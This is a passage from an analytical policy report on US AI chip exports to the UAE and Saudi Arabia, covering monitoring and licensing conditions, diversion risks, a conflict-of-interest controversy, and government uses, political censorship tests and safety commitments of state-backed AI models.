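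In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, according to Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026). The first phase was to start before the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain did not name. If every chip uses the same power, that customer would use about 16,000 GPUs, leaving about 11,000, slightly more than South Korea plans to buy for its frontier programme.

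The plan fits within the November 2025 limit if Humain has not already used up its allowance, but the company's larger plans exceed it. On the day of the approval, Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The xAI data centre alone is to draw 500 megawatts, enough for about 160,000 GPUs at the power per chip implied by the October plan. That is more than twice the most generous reading of the 35,000 limit.

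The published terms do not require any change in Humain's ownership, even though the company is almost entirely state-owned. They also do not show whether Humain must build a monitoring system like G42's.

More is known about King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a research university whose Shaheen III supercomputer includes export-controlled GPUs. KAUST's outside security consultant, Alvarez & Marsal, is approved by the US Commerce Department. In *Verifying the Stack*, the firm proposes that consultants like it become a standard part of large AI exports. It acknowledges that it has an interest in the question, and says that accreditation and conflicts of interest are still unsettled.

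Under KAUST's licence, a committee that has reviewed research computing since 2009 now also applies controls on AI models, screens projects for prohibited uses and oversees data. KAUST's supercomputing rules extend to staff, students, contractors and visiting partners, with separate access applications for organisations and individuals (KAUST, 2024). Even a student who wants a high-performance GPU must get approval under KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure*.

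The American licence goes much further than a promise not to resell chips, affecting who may do research, which projects they may run and how the university handles the models they train. Alvarez & Marsal argues that strict rules did not hold the research back, pointing to the machine's 22nd place in the June 2026 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. But that ranking measures only speed, so it can't show how many projects researchers gave up or never proposed.

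KAUST's president, Edward Byrne, indicated soon after his appointment that the university would cut ties with China if those ties endangered its access to American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*.

### Which conditions serve security

Export controls on Gulf data centres are meant mainly to stop people from moving chips to China, Chinese companies from using them remotely, and thieves from copying American technology or valuable models. A condition serves security if it makes one of these harder to do or easier to detect. The conditions differ a good deal in how well they do this.

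| Condition | Type | What the US side gave | Security value |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 removes Huawei equipment | Supplier | Microsoft's investment, with government backing | Real but limited |
| UAE invests in American infrastructure | Investment | Up to 500,000 chips a year in principle | Indirect |
| Security and reporting rules for G42 and Humain | Monitoring | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents each | Potentially high; terms secret |
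| Outside consultant and project screening at KAUST | Monitoring | Licensed GPUs for Shaheen III | High if the consultant is independent |
| G42 and Core42 become American | Ownership | Licence-free chips until April 2027 | Uncertain |
| UAE supports US defence policy | Diplomatic alignment | Better export status | Indirect |

Monitoring does the most for security because it directly tracks where the chips are and who uses them, but someone has to act on the findings. A live display of G42's chips is of little use if American officials do not look at it or if G42 supplies all the data without outside checks. KAUST's consultant is closer to an independent check but may be reluctant to upset a client.

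Removing Huawei equipment takes away one possible route into G42's systems, but it does not stop an approved customer from working for someone else.

An American owner would give US authorities more power over G42, because they could demand records from the parent company and punish it for violations. But American companies can commit violations too. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged people associated with a major server manufacturer over an alleged scheme to send billions of dollars' worth of US-assembled AI servers to China. The US also supplies KAUST and the Emirati armed forces without requiring American ownership. That makes it hard to see the demand on G42 as purely a security measure, especially since an American buyer would also get a share of its profits.

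The investment pledges are mostly commercial. They arguably help security, because the UAE would have more assets in the US to lose if it broke its promises and more of the world's computing capacity would be on American soil, but neither effect would reveal a smuggled chip. Diplomatic alignment has a similar weakness, since a government can be a loyal military partner and still fail to notice what a customer does in one of its data centres.

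Future conditions may require more of the checking to be done in hardware. Hancock reports that members of Congress want to add chip controls to this year's defence bill, including the Chip Security Act. Alvarez & Marsal describes the Act as setting standards for verification in hardware. The Act's sponsor has gone further and imagined chips with time-limited licences that could be renewed or revoked cryptographically.

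At present, G42 could keep running the chips it has after its approval ends. But if the US could revoke a chip's licence remotely, a Gulf state that owned its data centres and trained its own models could still lose the use of both.

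## Security concerns about diversion, remote access and influence

Even if the US could switch off exported chips remotely, this would address only some of the security concerns about Gulf data centres. Chips could be diverted to a user or country the US government has not authorised. An unauthorised customer could also use them over the internet without moving them. A thief could copy a model's parameters and run the model elsewhere. The concern about political influence is that someone could win a favourable licensing decision by enriching the officials responsible or their families. An enemy could also attack a data centre.

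Concerns about diversion, remote use and theft draw heavily on G42's history with Chinese companies.

### G42's Chinese partners

G42 bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI and owned about $100 million of shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to Fortune. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American officials had warned G42 and Emirati intelligence that China might be using these ties for espionage. The next month, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company could not "work with both sides" and would phase out Huawei hardware.

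On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the commerce secretary to investigate and to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Gallagher argued that American technology could pass from G42 to its Chinese affiliates, and that Huawei could get around US restrictions by using G42's cloud services. He also asked whether G42 was using its connections with Carnegie Mellon University and MBZUAI to transfer technology illicitly. His letter describes many business and research relationships, but it does not identify a particular chip or file that reached China.

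G42 categorically denied the allegations. G42's *Statement on the New York Times article* describes partnerships with Chinese companies as normal for a global technology business, and says the company adopted its strategy of not engaging with them in 2022. That date is hard to reconcile with Xiao's announcement in December 2023, unless G42 took two years to carry out the strategy. By February 2024 G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

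The sale may have changed less than it seemed to, because G42's China fund reportedly stayed in Abu Dhabi. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report from Senate Banking Democrats in June 2026, cites Bloomberg's reporting that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took on the fund.

The most serious allegation is that G42 gave Huawei technology that China then used to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 missiles. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, attributes it to a 2022 US intelligence assessment that the Financial Times reported on in October 2025. G42 called the accusation false and defamatory. The Biden administration considered putting G42 on the Entity List but did not.

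In July 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) repeated the concerns about G42's Chinese ties in a letter to the White House. Lawmakers also asked the National Intelligence Council for an official assessment of those ties, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024). If the council wrote one, it does not appear to be public, and outsiders could not test it without seeing its sources.

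At the February 2026 hearing where he praised G42's monitoring plans, Helberg also said the company had cut its ties to China "to the best of his knowledge". He cited "very thorough due diligence", according to a report by the Gulf business site AGBI that MEXC republished. Helberg belongs to an administration that wants to sell the chips, and he did not give critics at the hearing an independent audit. Still, G42 removed its Huawei equipment and gave Microsoft audit rights, so its most visible ties to China are probably gone. Whether it ever passed on sensitive technology remains disputed.

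### Missing chips and hidden customers

Some evidence suggests that AI chips have been diverted from the UAE, but it does not implicate G42. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites a source who told Reuters that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. The UAE is a large trading hub, and a dealer there reselling a few servers is a different problem from equipment going missing from a guarded data centre.

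The US government responds that the UAE now controls sensitive trade well. In its July 2026 Federal Register rule, BIS called the country a regional leader in such controls.

Losing even a small share of the chips would matter. The US-UAE framework allows up to 500,000 chips a year, and 1 percent of that is 5,000, more than Mistral used to train Large 4. But inspectors would not have to count every chip to notice. If 1 percent were missing from a site and inspectors checked 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one gap would be:

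1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Inspectors should be able to detect physical diversion of chips from a large data centre fairly easily, but only if they choose which chips to check and can see them for themselves.

Remote use is harder to detect because no chip goes missing. Mattone reports that critics fear the UAE will rent computing power to Beijing. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud operate in the UAE, though this does not show that they use restricted American chips there. TNW reports that US officials have also worried about Chinese firms getting advanced servers through overseas subsidiaries.

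BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies above the equivalent of about 330 B200s. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips could do this much work in a year:

330 chips × 2.2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 operations per second × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about as much computation as MBZUAI used to train all six K2 Horizon models, so G42 has to know who is behind even fairly small accounts.

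Helberg's answer is G42's planned monitoring system. He described it as a voluntary pilot that would combine cryptographic tracking with checks on end users (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

Customers can also hide their identities from American cloud companies operating in the United States. Moving the chips from Abu Dhabi to Virginia would not by itself prevent this, but US investigators could more easily demand the operator's records and question its staff.

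### Copies of American models

Theft of model weights is mainly a risk for American companies that run closed models in the Gulf. TII and MBZUAI publish the weights of their main models, so nobody needs to steal them. Theft would harm OpenAI, which is to use the Stargate site, much more.

A thief could copy a model without removing the original, so the owner might not notice. Even a model as large as Mistral Large 4 fits on a portable drive. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in its *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) that ties to G42 exposed Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI to Chinese theft of intellectual property. No one is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model from a Gulf data centre.

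Spies can target these companies anywhere. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Defense One (2026) that counterintelligence now has to protect a broader range of targets, especially private companies. When a data centre is abroad, the host government also has power over the site and many of the people who work there.

Since BIS dropped the diffusion rule's controls on model weights in November 2026, protecting the weights has depended more on the companies and any private agreements they have. The companies have a strong commercial reason to guard their models. They could also keep their newest models in the US and run older ones in the Gulf, but Emirati customers would then get worse service.

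### The World Liberty Financial investment

President Trump and his sons co-founded the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in 2024 with Steve Witkoff and his sons. Witkoff later became Trump's Middle East envoy. In January 2025, four days before Trump took office, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. A World Liberty spokesperson confirmed the transaction, according to *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026).

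The Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority argues that policies favourable to the UAE followed this investment. According to its report, the first payments were at least $187 million to Trump family entities and $31 million to the Witkoffs. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. The Democrats list ten policy actions that benefited the UAE, including an arms sale and several chip decisions, and say these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

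The table sets the main deals beside the chip decisions. It adds two events from after the Democrats' report.

| Date | Deal involving World Liberty | US decision on chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tahnoon-backed company buys 49% for $500 million | – |
| March 2025 | – | Treasury-led committee clears G42's investment in Cerebras |
| May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use its USD1 currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance | Administration abandons the diffusion rule and agrees the framework with the UAE |
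| November 2025 | – | G42 may buy up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents |
| July 2026 | – | G42 and UAE government agencies get licence-free access |
| August 2026 | Press reports that Tahnoon and co-investors hold 49% of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank | – |

The Binance deal could bring World Liberty income for years. USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital currency whose issuer holds assets such as cash in reserve to keep its value at one dollar. The Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that $2 billion of reserves earning 4 percent would bring in $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family.

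World Liberty called any link between the investment and chip policy "100% false". Trump said he had not known about the investment and that his sons handled such matters, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*. The White House said his children managed his assets in a trust and that there were no conflicts of interest. White House counsel David Warrington told CNN that Witkoff had divested from World Liberty and took no part in official matters that could affect his finances, KEYT reports. TNW notes that no one involved has been found to have acted improperly.

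The trust is a weak answer to the concern about conflicts of interest, because a president can still benefit politically or personally when his family makes money. Helberg gave Congress a better answer when he said that the accusation assumes the UAE got technology it could not otherwise have had, whereas the administration wants to export AI chips anyway. The record partly supports him, since the administration abandoned the diffusion rule for every country and approved the same number of chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain and for G42 on the same day.

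The July 2026 rule is harder to explain as general policy. It gave the UAE a status that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). BIS also promised favourable treatment for MGX, the company that used USD1, but published no criteria for it. However, the UAE had just supported the US in a war against Iran, which could explain the better status without any improper influence.

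The order of events cannot settle this, but internal records could show who proposed each decision and whether political appointees overruled licensing staff. Representative Ro Khanna opened an investigation in February 2026, and leading Senate Democrats have asked the Republican majority for hearings, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). As the minority, the Democrats cannot hold those hearings or compel witnesses on their own. International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that the deal was still drawing scrutiny in late November.

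The investment creates a security problem even if nobody traded chips for it. An official who found that G42 had broken its conditions would have to recommend penalties for a company whose chairman is in business with the president's family. The official might do so anyway, but outsiders would have less reason to trust a decision not to penalize G42.

### Attacks on data centres

Physical attack is the only one of these risks that has caused undisputed damage to Gulf data centres. The Iran war began in February 2026, and Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Amazon sites in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

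In early April Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening the "complete and utter annihilation" of the Stargate site, according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The threat applied only if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. The Guards had also named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, including G42, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

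Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) treats the threat to Stargate as credible because Iran had already struck commercial data centres. It also argues that the American military and its allies increasingly rely on AI infrastructure for decisions, which gives an enemy a military reason to attack that infrastructure. Stargate is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war.

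G42 says work on the campus is going as planned and that it continually reviews the details for security. But Reuters' sources, as reported by The Straits Times, said the original plan for a single campus of 26 square kilometres had changed substantially. The first gigawatt would stay there, with more protection from air attack, while the rest would probably go to sites across the UAE. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, and were adding drone and missile interceptors to the design. Reuters could not establish how much this would cost or how long it would delay construction.

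Spreading the chips across distant sites would limit the damage from any one strike, but it would make large training runs harder and give American inspectors more places to visit. Scattered data centres are better suited to answering users' requests, since each can run its own copy of a model.

### Whether to sell the chips

Supporters of the sales argue that the US gains more by supplying its allies than by refusing them. The Trump administration has said that blanket restrictions could push allies towards Chinese suppliers. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, and Vice President JD Vance argued for faster building and less government control, and the Council on Foreign Relations sees the Gulf deals as an extension of that approach. Mohammed Soliman's paper for the Middle East Institute presents the approvals as a model other countries could follow, in which clear standards would encourage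 emerging markets to choose American technology. In Al Otaiba (2026), *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington points to his country's record as an ally under six presidents.

Critics worry about supervision and about the US giving away bargaining power. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the US got for relaxing controls on the UAE. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July decision corrupt, according to Mattone. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, some officials and lawmakers had earlier objected that the US raised a proposed limit of 100,000 chips a year to 500,000 without demanding more security in return. In criticising sales to China, Buchanan argued that the US should fully exploit its lead in chips. The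 same reasoning supports a harder bargain with the Gulf.

Senate Democrats add that the exports deprive American developers of chips they need, CEPA reports. This is true if those developers have powered data centres waiting for chips, but if they are short of electricity or buildings, some of the exported chips would otherwise sit unused.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* takes a middle position and supports exports in return for clear conditions and concessions. It notes that American controls on chipmaking tools limit the number and quality of chips that Chinese firms can make. If China could not have supplied Abu Dhabi with enough good chips, the US could have asked for more without losing the customer. Peng Xiao's remark in 2023 that his Chinese partners were "not leaders in this domain" supports this view. US leverage now depends on how many competitive chips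 China could deliver to the Gulf each year after meeting its own needs.

It is easier to establish whether the US can supervise the chips. American inspectors could publish how often they visited, whether they chose which chips to check and how many they could not find. An independent auditor could test whether G42 knows who owns its customers. Supervision also depends on whether BIS has enough staff to act on the findings. The bureau's head has said enforcement is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). BIS expects the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, which should save some work but also removes about 50 chances a year to question a buyer before delivery.

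Without such results, the case for selling under monitoring relies largely on assurances from G42 and from officials who support the sales. If G42 asks BIS to extend the approval that ends in April 2027, BIS would have a good opportunity to demand an audit.

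## Government uses and political control of the models

A government that backs an AI developer can become the first large customer for its model, or order versions that only officials or soldiers may use. It can also influence the model's answers through the training data, the rules for suppliers or a filter on the finished service. Officials publish a fair amount about civilian contracts, less about military ones, and very little about how their models answer political questions. An audit of G42's data centres could show who uses the chips, but not what a government does with the models.

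### Japanese officials as first customers

Japan has the best-documented programme. Its Digital Agency, which runs shared government computer systems, built an AI service for civil servants called Gennai. About 100,000 officials could use it by the end of May 2026, according to the agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026). The trial was due to expand to about 180,000 officials, with the defence ministry among the bodies joining from June.

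In May the agency signed contracts with NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks to try their models, which the companies had to offer free of charge until March 2027. The agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) sets out a plan to start paying for the best ones after that. The agency openly wants to create steady demand for Japanese models, so its purchases will partly be a subsidy, but they will depend on officials finding the models useful.

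When the agency signed the contracts, Gennai's chat function ran on Anthropic's Claude models and Amazon's Nova Lite. A PLaMo model from Preferred Networks already translated between Japanese and English. The agency planned to compare three of the domestic models with the existing ones between September and November. Officials in these tests see answers in random order, without the models' names, and pick the one they prefer, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. The Korean ministry could have avoided much of its dispute with Motif by testing users' preferences this way.

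Some of the planned uses are politically significant. NTT Docomo Business is developing a tool that drafts ministers' answers to parliamentary questions, searches past records for evidence and checks for contradictions. In a 2025 trial, Fujitsu (2026) used its Takane model to sort public comments for a central agency by whether they supported or opposed a proposal. If a model miscounts the opponents, the agency will misjudge public opinion, although officials can catch this by rereading a random sample of comments. A tool that drafts answers from old ones will tend to repeat the existing position, which is harder to notice.

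Local governments are trying the models too. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists a trial of PLaMo in five municipalities in Hyogo Prefecture and another of NTT's tsuzumi 2 for residents' services.

### Military versions in South Korea and France

South Korea's defence ministry wants to build its own models on the national foundation model. 김동원 (2026), in *국방부, 독자 AI 기반 '전장 특화모델' 만든다*, describes a plan for three models, each trained on data at a different level of secrecy. A general defence model would use public military data, and an administrative model would use unpublished data. A battlefield model would use secret data and support command decisions and weapons systems. The ministry also plans software modules that analyse images of targets, help draw situation maps and recommend courses of action.

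An official presented this plan at a seminar in September 2026, and the report of it mentions no contract for any of the three models. As groundwork, the ministry selected 150 important military datasets in December 2025 and intends to open five centres where companies can work with military data. The first was due on 17 September but opened on 12 October, according to Jhoo (2026), in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*. The ministry is pairing the plan with a defence AI law, which 오동룡 (2026), in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*, presents as part of the same effort to build trust.

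A model can sometimes reproduce its training text, so the ministry would have to keep the battlefield model's weights as secret as the data it was trained on. Outsiders may be able to examine the Korean base model but will probably never see the version used to advise commanders.

Companies that lost the national contest can still sell to the military. Lee (2026) reports in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* that Naver Cloud and NC AI, which the science ministry dropped in January, are pursuing defence customers. But the contest's remaining teams have an advantage if the defence ministry insists on building on their models.

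France is further along, since its armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) reports that the partnership is used to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run a robotic unit called Pendragon. A lawyer can correct errors in a draft contract, but errors in directing robots could be much more dangerous. The published summary does not separate what Mistral's models do in Pendragon from what soldiers and other software do.

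Mistral is also involved in Arcadia, a French command-and-control programme with the defence companies Thales and Safran. Arcadia failed to win European funding because it seemed too French for the time being, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). France's neighbours may still see a model that France calls European as a French national tool.

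The table separates agreements from plans.

| Country | Use | Basis | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Five domestic models for officials | Signed contracts | Trial |
| Japan | Drafting answers to parliament | Project assigned to NTT Docomo Business | In development |
| France | Arms contracts, naval planning, Pendragon | Framework agreement | Reported in use |
| France | Arcadia command system | Government programme | Without EU funding |
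| South Korea | Three levels of defence models | Ministry presentation | Announced |
| South Korea | Cybersecurity model for the public sector | Minister's announcement | Due by the end of 2026 |

South Korea would build its cybersecurity model by further training its existing national model on security data, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end*. The science minister has also promised to try to match Mythos, a much larger task.

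### The UAE and the ToTok allegations

The table has no row for the UAE because no comparable contract or official list of uses appears to be public for Falcon, Jais or K2. The US rule of July 2026 lets the Emirati armed forces import AI chips without a licence, but it does not show which models they run. The best-known allegation that a G42-linked product served the Emirati state predates all of these models.

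ToTok was a free app for messages, voice calls and video calls. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government used it to track users' conversations, movements, relationships and appointments. DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019) reports that the newspaper cited American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment, and that Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

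Corporate records suggest a link between ToTok and the Emirati state. The Associated Press' *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* found that G42 was ToTok's only registered shareholder, though co-founder Giacomo Ziani mentioned another substantial investor whom he would not name. Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, identified G42's only listed director as the public relations manager of Sheikh Tahnoon's office. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had earlier run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati security firm that hired former American intelligence staff.

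G42 told the Associated Press that it had "no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever", but it did not address the surveillance allegation or answer further questions. Ziani denied that ToTok collected conversations and said he knew nothing of links to Emirati intelligence. In a statement carried by Firstpost, the co-founders called their accusers people "who manufacture lies". The telecoms regulator said that Emirati law prohibits unlawful interception and that all certified apps comply, according to Arab News' *UAE denies developing popular Mideast app as spy tool*.

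Patrick Wardle, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, analysed ToTok and concluded that it "simply does what it claims to do". Ziani quoted this in the app's defence, but in his next sentence Wardle described the genius of a mass surveillance operation. An app like this needs no hidden code to be useful for spying. Users gave ToTok access to their microphones, photos and locations, and many had little choice of app because the UAE blocked Skype, WhatsApp calls and FaceTime.

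Public evidence shows that the state could easily have used ToTok for surveillance. It does not show which data reached an intelligence agency, because the assessment behind the main allegation is classified. Nor does it show that G42's language models serve the same purpose. But anyone who hosts a chatbot can read what users type, and people tell chatbots about their health, money and politics. A user who downloads Jais and runs it on a private computer avoids this risk.

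### Tests of political answers

Japan's Digital Agency tests AI models on the government's views. It gave each applicant's model 50 questions in an online session and kept the questions secret until then. Most were about subjects such as invented facts, administrative law and discriminatory language. One category covered Japanese values, views of history and the government's official positions, and its published sample question is about the importance of the Meiji Restoration of 1868.

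The agency's stated aim is for the model to explain history and official views correctly. This could mean that the model must state the government's position accurately, which is useful to an official drafting a minister's speech. It could also mean that the model must present that position as the truth, which would be more worrying. The agency published no marking scheme that would show which it meant.

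Researchers have studied political answers mainly in American and Chinese models. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted refusals and error messages as hard censorship, and omitting or playing down important facts as soft censorship. They found some censorship everywhere, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. The languages included Arabic, but none of the models came from an Arab country.

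*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) compared American and Chinese models on seven disputed topics. Positive scores favour the American side and negative scores the Chinese. On Taiwan, American models averaged +0.82 and Chinese models −0.68. On the dollar's dominance and the BRICS group of emerging economies, both groups favoured the Chinese side, at −1.02 and −1.16. A developer's country therefore mattered most on questions of sovereignty.

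The closest evidence for Arabic models comes from a developer. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a safety test with politically sensitive regional questions from two perspectives, "Governmental and Oppositional". The model should respond safely and without bias towards either side. The 8-billion-parameter Jais 2 averaged 87.9 across five safety scores, compared with 86.4 for a similar Falcon-H1 model, 80.8 for Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and 92.9 for Qatar's Fanar. These averages also cover topics such as privacy and offensive language, so they do not rank the models' political independence. A model may also score well by declining to discuss the opposition.

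Researchers working on Arabic models often treat political and cultural sensitivity together. *FanarGuard*, a 2025 paper on a filter for Arabic models, lists secularism, Islamic governance, blasphemy laws and homosexuality among its cultural awareness topics, alongside halal food and marriage. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) defines cultural safety issues to include political conflicts and references to institutions. People in the region disagree about these subjects, so a filter that enforces one view as the culture's own favors the people who hold that view.

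The Korean evidence concerns cultural knowledge. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in six languages, from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. On the Korean questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87.6 percent and Naver's HyperCLOVA X scored 71.7 percent. These percentages are consistent with a set of 145 questions, which would mean GPT-4o answered 23 more correctly, too large a gap to be chance. HyperCLOVA X still beat the large French and Chinese models by at least 14 points.

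Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers of the various languages to rate answers without knowing which model had written them. HyperCLOVA X scored 4.7 out of 5 on cultural fit for continuing a Korean novel, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored 4.8 to HyperCLOVA X's 4.3 for answering questions. With so few raters, neither difference is reliable. The models are also old by now, and a model's knowledge of Joseon dynasty festivals doesn't show how it discusses a current president.

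No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how the main Gulf, Korean and Indian models answer questions critical of their own governments. Such a study would be cheap. Researchers could write 200 questions about scandals, protests and prisoners in the model's home country and 200 matching ones about other countries, then count refusals. If the model refused 20 percent of the first set and 10 percent of the second, the standard error of the difference would be:

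√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035

The gap of 0.10 is almost three times that, so 400 questions would be enough to detect it. Detecting soft censorship would take more work, because native speakers would have to judge what each answer left out.

### Protecting a culture or controlling information

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) makes a practical case for national models. Officials need a model that accounts for local history, customs and political context, and a model that defaults to foreign law could give citizens unlawful advice. But the paper also suggests that a proprietary model combined with a controlled collection of documents may sometimes be safer. A government can therefore fix many legal errors without training a model.

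The cultural case for state-backed models is harder to separate from political control. The same paper notes that governments may use culturally aligned models to preserve traditions through education, public communication and work with young people. A government could use the same model to teach children folk tales and the official account of a war. Japan's state research institute NICT describes its 208-billion-parameter model as faithful to Japanese culture and identity, but Japanese people do not all agree on what that identity is.

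A model trained in a country does not necessarily reflect that country's values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave American and Chinese models two surveys of moral and social values and compared their answers with those of people in both countries. All the models answered more like Americans, even though China requires its developers to embed socialist values. Chinese models do, however, differ sharply from American ones on Taiwan.

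A likely explanation is that a model's general attitudes come from an enormous amount of text, while a developer can change its answers on Taiwan with a filter or a fairly small number of examples. If so, political control is easier than cultural protection. A government that pays for a model to preserve national values could end up with one that has largely American attitudes but gives official answers on the few subjects the government cares about most.

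Political control of a model does more harm when people can't easily use another one. South Koreans who distrust a state-backed chatbot can switch to a foreign one, but people have less choice where a government blocks the alternatives, as the UAE did with calling apps, or makes one model compulsory in schools.

Open weights make political control easier to detect and remove because researchers can question a model privately, compare versions and retrain it. Perplexity retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to remove its political restrictions. But a government can still add a filter or hidden instructions to the official service, which most people will use. Researchers would have to ask the downloaded model and the public chatbot the same questions and compare the answers to detect these changes.

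Researchers can use published training data to look for the causes of a model's answers on political topics. They could count how often the text mentions a particular protest or prisoner and check whether the developer removed certain newspapers. MBZUAI has made this unusually easy by publishing pre-training data for K2 Horizon. However, Arabic is not among K2 Horizon's listed supported languages, so checking its data would reveal little about the models that Abu Dhabi's other developers offer to Arabic speakers.

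## Safety commitments and whether they are kept

Some state-backed developers have promised to test whether their models could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company, and to explain how they test. They have mostly published rules and procedures, and outsiders still have few test results to check. These tests take more specialised work than testing a chatbot for political bias, which anyone with a list of questions can do, and developers usually run them themselves.

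### What the signatories promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about severe risks. Four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each signatory to assess a model's risks before releasing it, set thresholds for the risks it would consider intolerable, and explain how it will keep its models below them. If it can't keep a model below those thresholds, it promises not to develop or release it. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to publicly explain later changes.

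Four signatories have some state backing: G42, TII, Mistral and Naver, whose cloud company was in the South Korean contest until January 2026.

METR, an American research group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tracks which signatories have published a frontier safety policy. Such a policy states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve such policies, including G42's and Naver's. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, TII and Mistral were among the signatories without one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

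Mistral had still not published a full safety framework by the middle of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had seven experts grade nine companies, and Mistral came last with an F. But the experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause, so backsliding is not limited to companies with state support.

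TII and Mistral might argue that the commitments do not cover their models. The text defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and none of the four state-backed signatories has such a model. This argument is reasonable for the promises about testing but weaker as an excuse for not publishing a framework, because the signatories promised one by a fixed date and G42 met that deadline with models that were no closer to the frontier.

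The list of signatories also omits most of the developers that now matter, including MBZUAI, Humain, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Sarvam. In Abu Dhabi, the largest training runs have moved from TII, a signatory, to MBZUAI.

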